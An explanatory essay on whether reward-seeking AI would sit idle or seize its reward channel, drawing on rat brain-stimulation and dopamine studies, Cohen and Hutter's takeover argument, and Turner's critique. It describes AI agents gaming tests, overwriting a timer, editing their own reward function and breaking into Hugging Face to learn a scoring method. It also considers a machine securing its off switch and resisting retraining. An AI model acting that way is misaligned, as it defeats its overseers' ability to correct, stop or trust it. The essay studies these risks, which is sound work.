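Olds's rats would violate several of these assumptions, including the first, and so would some machines. Cohen thinks that an agent that had only ever seen chessboards and played chess would probably violate the third, because the idea that reward comes from winning at chess is much simpler than the idea that it comes from a memory cell in a computer on a planet. He expects agents that do useful work in the real world to consider the second idea much more easily.

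Foresight matters most for the fourth assumption. Cohen writes that a short horizon would cast serious doubt on it, because the test would take up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. Suppose the agent gives up ten steps of reward to run the test with the paper. That is about 65% of the total discounted reward an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can expect, but only about 0.1% for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9999. The agent with the lower discount factor might never find out that it could control its own reward. Cohen adds that an agent that has stopped learning can't run the test, but he doubts that many developers would give up continual learning without a good reason.

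The claim that the agent would never stop reducing its risk also depends on its horizon. If the machine that has cut its risk to 0.0001 could cut it to 0.00001 with one more unrewarded step, its choice would depend on its discount factor. At 0.99, it would stop, because its reward is worth about 99.0 if it stops and 98.9 if it takes the step. At 0.9999, it would continue, because the step raises the value from about 5,000 to about 9,090. A machine that kept receiving its reward while it worked, and had no penalty for effort, would continue at either discount factor. Cohen and Hutter seem to have this sort of machine in mind, since a camera with a piece of paper in front of it needs no further attention.

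The agent must also be able to think clearly while it receives the maximum reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares the agent to a heroin addict, except that there is no reason for the reward to impair the agent's thinking.

Some readers reject the inference that a machine will pursue a reward because it knows about it. In one reply to the essay on the Alignment Forum, a reader points out that a monk may understand that narcotics would feel intensely rewarding and still not want them. Whether training produces machines that aim at reward at all is a separate question from how far ahead they look.

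Designers could also make an agent short-sighted on purpose. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes a design called Boxed Myopic AI, which tries only to maximise its reward in the current episode. The agent would share a sealed room with a human operator until the episode ended, and tripwires would end the episode if anything threatened the seal. The agent might still understand how to take over the world outside, but it couldn't do so in time to increase its reward for the current episode.

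This deliberately puts an agent in the rat's situation, with no way to reach the outside world and no reason to care about what happens later. Cohen thinks it could work, but that few developers would choose it unless they worried about this particular danger or the law required it. It would be troublesome to set up, and many people want agents that plan over long periods.

### Where current systems stand

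AI systems can already carry out much longer plans than a rat can. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

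In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the chart, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. We therefore can't tell from METR's figures whether the best models can manage tasks that take people two days or two weeks.

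A time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete, not how far ahead it cares about. A model that can finish a 16-hour task might care about nothing beyond the end of that task, much like Boxed Myopic AI. Developers often train language models on separate tasks, each with its own score, which may give a model little reason to care about its reward in later tasks. A model with a short time horizon might care about the distant future but be unable to carry out a plan to protect anything in it. To behave as the seizure view predicts, a machine would need both concern for the distant future and the ability to act on it.

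In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The incident is evidence about how agents pursue a score, but not about how they would behave once their reward was secure.

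## Whether intense reward impairs thinking

A far-sighted machine can defend its reward only if it can still reason while receiving it. People on strong drugs often can't reason, and *AGI and Wireheading* contains two stories about what this might mean for machines.

One participant tells an optimistic story and a pessimistic one, without saying which is likelier. In the optimistic story, people can't think straight during an intense high because dopamine is involved in ordinary thinking as well as reward, and a flood of it interferes, "or something like that". A machine that worked this way would become stupid as soon as it flooded itself with reward, so "you can just walk over and turn it off". In the pessimistic story, the machine reasons as well as ever however much reward it gets, either because its designers wanted that or as a side effect of another choice, so it could take control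 of its off switch.

A machine that foresaw its own stupor could first secure its power supply and keep people from interfering, so the stupor might not prevent harm. Impairment is most likely to keep a machine harmless if the machine gets hooked before it can plan, as the rats did.

### Rats choosing between pulses

Electrical brain stimulation is a good way to test whether intense reward impairs thinking, because it rewards an animal without a drug. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) tested 18 rats with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle.

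Thirteen of the rats chose between two strengths of stimulation. A rat started each trial by poking its nose into a food tray, which brought out two levers. Each lever delivered half a second of current, at different pulse frequencies. After 20 practice trials with one lever at a time, the rat had 100 free choices. The experimenters then swapped the levers and repeated the procedure. Later, the same rats did a shorter version of the task in which they chose between different numbers of sugar pellets, from one to six.

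The rats chose the stronger stimulation more often than chance, even when the frequencies differed by 5 Hz or less. On average, they completed over 85% of the available trials. With pellets, they preferred the larger number overall, but in some comparisons, such as four against five, the preference was too weak to distinguish from chance. The preference for more pellets also faded during the session, and the rats completed far fewer of the trials.

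McMurray and colleagues tested these differences with F, a statistic that compares the variation between conditions with the remaining variation. F also depends on the number of measurements, so a larger F doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect. For the effect of a bigger difference between the two options, F was 13.1 with stimulation and 8.6 with pellets. For the change in preference during a session, it was 5.8 with stimulation and 25.3 with pellets. Both changes during a session were statistically significant, although the paper describes the preference for stronger stimulation as stable.

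This is weaker evidence against the optimistic story than the paper's title suggests. An "accurate" decision meant choosing the larger reward, and a rat that has eaten a lot of sugar has less reason to care which reward is larger. The rats also always did the stimulation task first. The comparison may therefore mainly show that food is difficult to use as a reward in experiments.

More importantly, the rats made each decision at least five seconds after the previous pulse train, and a full session of 240 trials contained only two minutes of stimulation. The reward also may not have been very intense. When the other five rats chose between stimulation and one or two sugar pellets, they either preferred the sugar or showed no clear preference. The study does show that a rewarding pulse need not impair the next decision.

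Rossi and Stutz's playback experiment comes closer to testing whether rats can think during the reward, because their rats kept pressing for food and water while the pulses arrived. Furlanetti and colleagues' rats also kept feeding themselves during weeks of constant stimulation and suffered no lasting harm. But eating and pressing a familiar lever take little thought, so neither experiment shows whether a rat could have learned something new or changed its plans.

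### What extra dopamine does to judgement

Drugs impair some kinds of decision, and one set of experiments helps separate dopamine's effect from a drug's other effects. In *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states*, Verharen, de Jong and colleagues (2018) gave rats two holes to poke, only one of which delivered sugar. Over 150 trials, the holes switched roles each time a rat chose correctly five times in a row.

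Rats on cocaine or amphetamine found the first correct hole as quickly as usual, but then managed fewer switches than without the drug. They would get sugar from one hole and then try a second, as if they hadn't fully learned that the second hole no longer gave sugar.

Verharen and colleagues fitted a standard learning model to the choices. If V is the value the rat places on a hole and r is the reward it gets there, then

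new V = V + α × (r − V)

The learning rate α sets how far each result changes the rat's estimate of a hole's value, and the model allows one rate for wins and another for losses. The drugs lowered the rate for losses but not the rate for wins. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a rat values a hole at 0.8 and gets nothing from it. With a loss rate of 0.5 its estimate falls to 0.4, but with a rate of 0.1 it falls only to 0.72, so the rat will probably try the hole again.

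Cocaine and amphetamine have many effects, so the experimenters next raised dopamine more selectively. They used viruses to make certain nerve cells respond to an otherwise largely inactive drug. In one group of rats, these cells ran from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region involved in reward. Activating them raised dopamine there and produced the same trouble with switching. Activating a neighbouring pathway to the prefrontal cortex did not impair switching. When the experimenters also blocked dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the rats switched normally.

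This is good evidence that the impairment can come from the reward system itself. Dopamine neurons normally fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive, and in four rats tested for this they still did so during the activation. But dopamine levels were now so high that the dip probably no longer fell low enough for the rats to learn from it.

The rats' other abilities were less impaired than the optimistic view requires. They worked about as hard as usual for sugar when each helping took ten presses, and pressed less when they had already eaten their fill of it. But they adjusted poorly when outcomes got worse. In another task, one lever always gave one pellet, and a second gave three pellets with a chance that fell from certainty to 1 in 12 during the session. By the end, the second lever yielded an average of a quarter of a pellet per press, but rats with the activated pathway still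 chose it too often. When the chance rose during the session instead, their choices were close to normal. They also took as much sugar as ever when it came with a growing risk of a foot shock, which made other rats take much less.

Verharen and colleagues did not test whether the rats found the activation itself rewarding, so it may not have been much like a high. But people with raised dopamine show a similar pattern. According to *Neuroscientific Model of Motivational Process*, a review, Parkinson's patients on dopamine treatment gambled and ate compulsively much more often. Compulsive gamblers judge losses poorly, but they can still manage practical tasks such as getting to a casino.

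Some of the damage from drugs also lasts longer than the reward. In *Withdrawal from escalated cocaine self-administration impairs reversal learning*, the rats most prone to increase their cocaine intake were still slow to abandon an unrewarded choice eight days after their last session. The high had ended long before, so it can't explain the slowness. Heroin and alcohol also make people drowsy, which would make them easy to disarm whether or not they felt pleasure.

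A machine that shared the rats' impairment would be easier to stop in one way and harder in others. It might fail to notice that an old defence had stopped working. But threats and penalties would have less effect on it, and it could still carry out a plan it had made earlier. It would therefore be unlikely to simply let someone turn it off.

### Where a machine's reward goes

Reward can disturb a brain's thinking partly because dopamine has two roles. The review *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences* describes a proposal that quick bursts of dopamine act as a teaching signal, and that dopamine also represents how worthwhile it is to spend energy, attention or time on something now. In *The role of dopamine in dynamic effort-reward integration*, people who took levodopa, which raises dopamine, applied more force when pursuing large rewards without being aware of it.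 The extra dopamine changed their behavior in the moment, apart from any effect it had on learning.

In most artificial systems trained by reinforcement learning, reward does only the first job. The system is a network whose weights turn an observation into an action. A separate training program then reads the reward and changes the weights. In a simple version,

change in weights = η × (r − m) × g

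Here r is the reward, m is its running average, η is a small constant, and g is the change that would make the action just taken more likely. The calculation that chose the action does not use the reward. If somebody replaced a reward of 1 with 1,000, the network would finish its current computation exactly as before.

A machine that sets its reward to 1,000 might think less well after the next update. The change in its weights could be about a thousand times larger than with a reward of 1, and a change that big could wreck the network. This is perhaps the closest machine counterpart to a damaging flood in an animal's brain. But designers routinely limit the size of updates to keep training stable, and a machine whose reward can't exceed 1 per step can't cause the problem by setting its reward to the maximum.

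An unbounded reward could also reproduce the rats' trouble with losses. Computers often store numbers in a 32-bit format that keeps only about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 minus 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. A machine that had written enormous values into its reward register might therefore be unable to detect a small drop. The machine could avoid this problem by writing a smaller number.

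Some designs feed the reward back to the agent. Ring and Orseau's agent, for example, receives it as part of each observation. But the reward is a number for the agent to reason about, and a high number needn't make its reasoning worse. A machine modelled closely on the brain could be different, because its designers might copy both of dopamine's roles. One participant in the Numenta thread thinks the relationship between rewards, reinforcement and goals should be adjustable. If so, designers could in principle make a machine's thinking fail when its reward gets too high. They would have to do this deliberately, and the machine would have a reason to remove the feature before raising its reward.

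There may be no reward after training, because developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it and nothing then needs to compute a reward. A commenter on Alex Turner's essay *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* makes this point and suggests that a released system that wanted reward might become confused and behave incoherently. Another commenter replies that the first AIs as capable as people may keep learning after release, and so would still have a reward signal to take over.

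Fixed weights also make the system unlike Olds's rat, which soon gave up once the current stopped. A released model keeps whatever tendencies training gave it, so removing the reward wouldn't by itself make it passive.

### Whether trained systems aim at reward

Both the idle view and the seizure view assume a machine that wants its reward. Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such machines. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations for recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may end up caring about rubbish and bins without caring about the reward. Turner limited the argument to training methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, such as PPO.

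He also argued that for reward to become a system's chief goal, the system would have to start pursuing it early in training, before it had learned that reward existed. He has since withdrawn this argument for language models, because they learn about reward from human writing before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore already have thoughts about getting reward, and reinforcement learning can strengthen those thoughts.

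Turner still thinks the evidence favours his conclusion. In his later essay, he distinguishes trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake from finding an unintended way to satisfy the scoring, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. He says language models often game the scoring like this but almost never try to raise the signal itself. An Anthropic experiment led Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function, and Claude changed it in 8 of 33,000 trials.

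That low rate is not conclusive. If training heavily rewarded even one success, further successes would become more likely. A model may also have refrained because it had learned not to tamper, regardless of its goals.

Other people think Turner's argument covers too few systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in reply to his 2022 essay, cites the writer Gwern Branwen's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The clearest case is planning agents like Ring and Orseau's, which by definition choose whatever they predict will bring the most reward. One reader of Turner's later essay finds it plausible that trained AIs would care about literal reward too. The reader suspects that many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably, and thinks people mostly avoid drugs because drugs are a poor way to get reward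 over a lifetime.

Another reader compares reward with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes without making them want to fill test tubes with their DNA. The comparison shows that selecting for something needn't produce a desire for it, but not how often it does. It is also limited because our ancestors didn't know about genes when selection began.

The behaviour of recent language models doesn't fit neatly on either side. One reader describes OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, as wanting to "solve the task", sometimes by odd methods that training had never rewarded. Solving it seems to mean something closer to what a scorer would accept than to what the user meant, so tampering with the tests can count. But this reader doubts that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could. Another reader mentions a model that was told to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer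 so that it always showed zero seconds. This counts as tampering with the reward only if the timer is part of the reward, rather than an input to its calculation.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to find out how a test was scored, went to much greater lengths. This is strong evidence that some systems act on beliefs about scoring, but weaker evidence about why the score matters to them. Turner points out that a model that writes about getting a high reward might want the reward itself or might just mean doing well, and the two motives can produce identical behaviour.

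He predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that, in varied situations, chooses a higher reward signal without the task over the task without the signal more than 70% of the time. He has said he would change his mind if it produced such a system and the system also tried to influence the signal itself.

If Turner is right, most trained systems won't take over their reward channel, so neither the idle view nor the seizure view describes them. They could still be dangerous. A robot that cared only about tidying would have a reason to stop people from retraining it to care about something else.

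A system that wants to score well on its current task doesn't fit the idle view well, because each new task gives it something to do. It might attack whatever does the scoring, as the seizure view predicts. But if it cares only about the task, it has little reason to keep what it seized after the task ends.

The two views apply most directly to a system that wants the signal itself and still receives it after release. The stupor of an intoxicated person offers little reassurance about such a system, because under current training methods a maximum reward wouldn't stop it from thinking. If the system wanted the signal but no longer received it, it might become incoherent, as the reader suggested, or try to get back into training.
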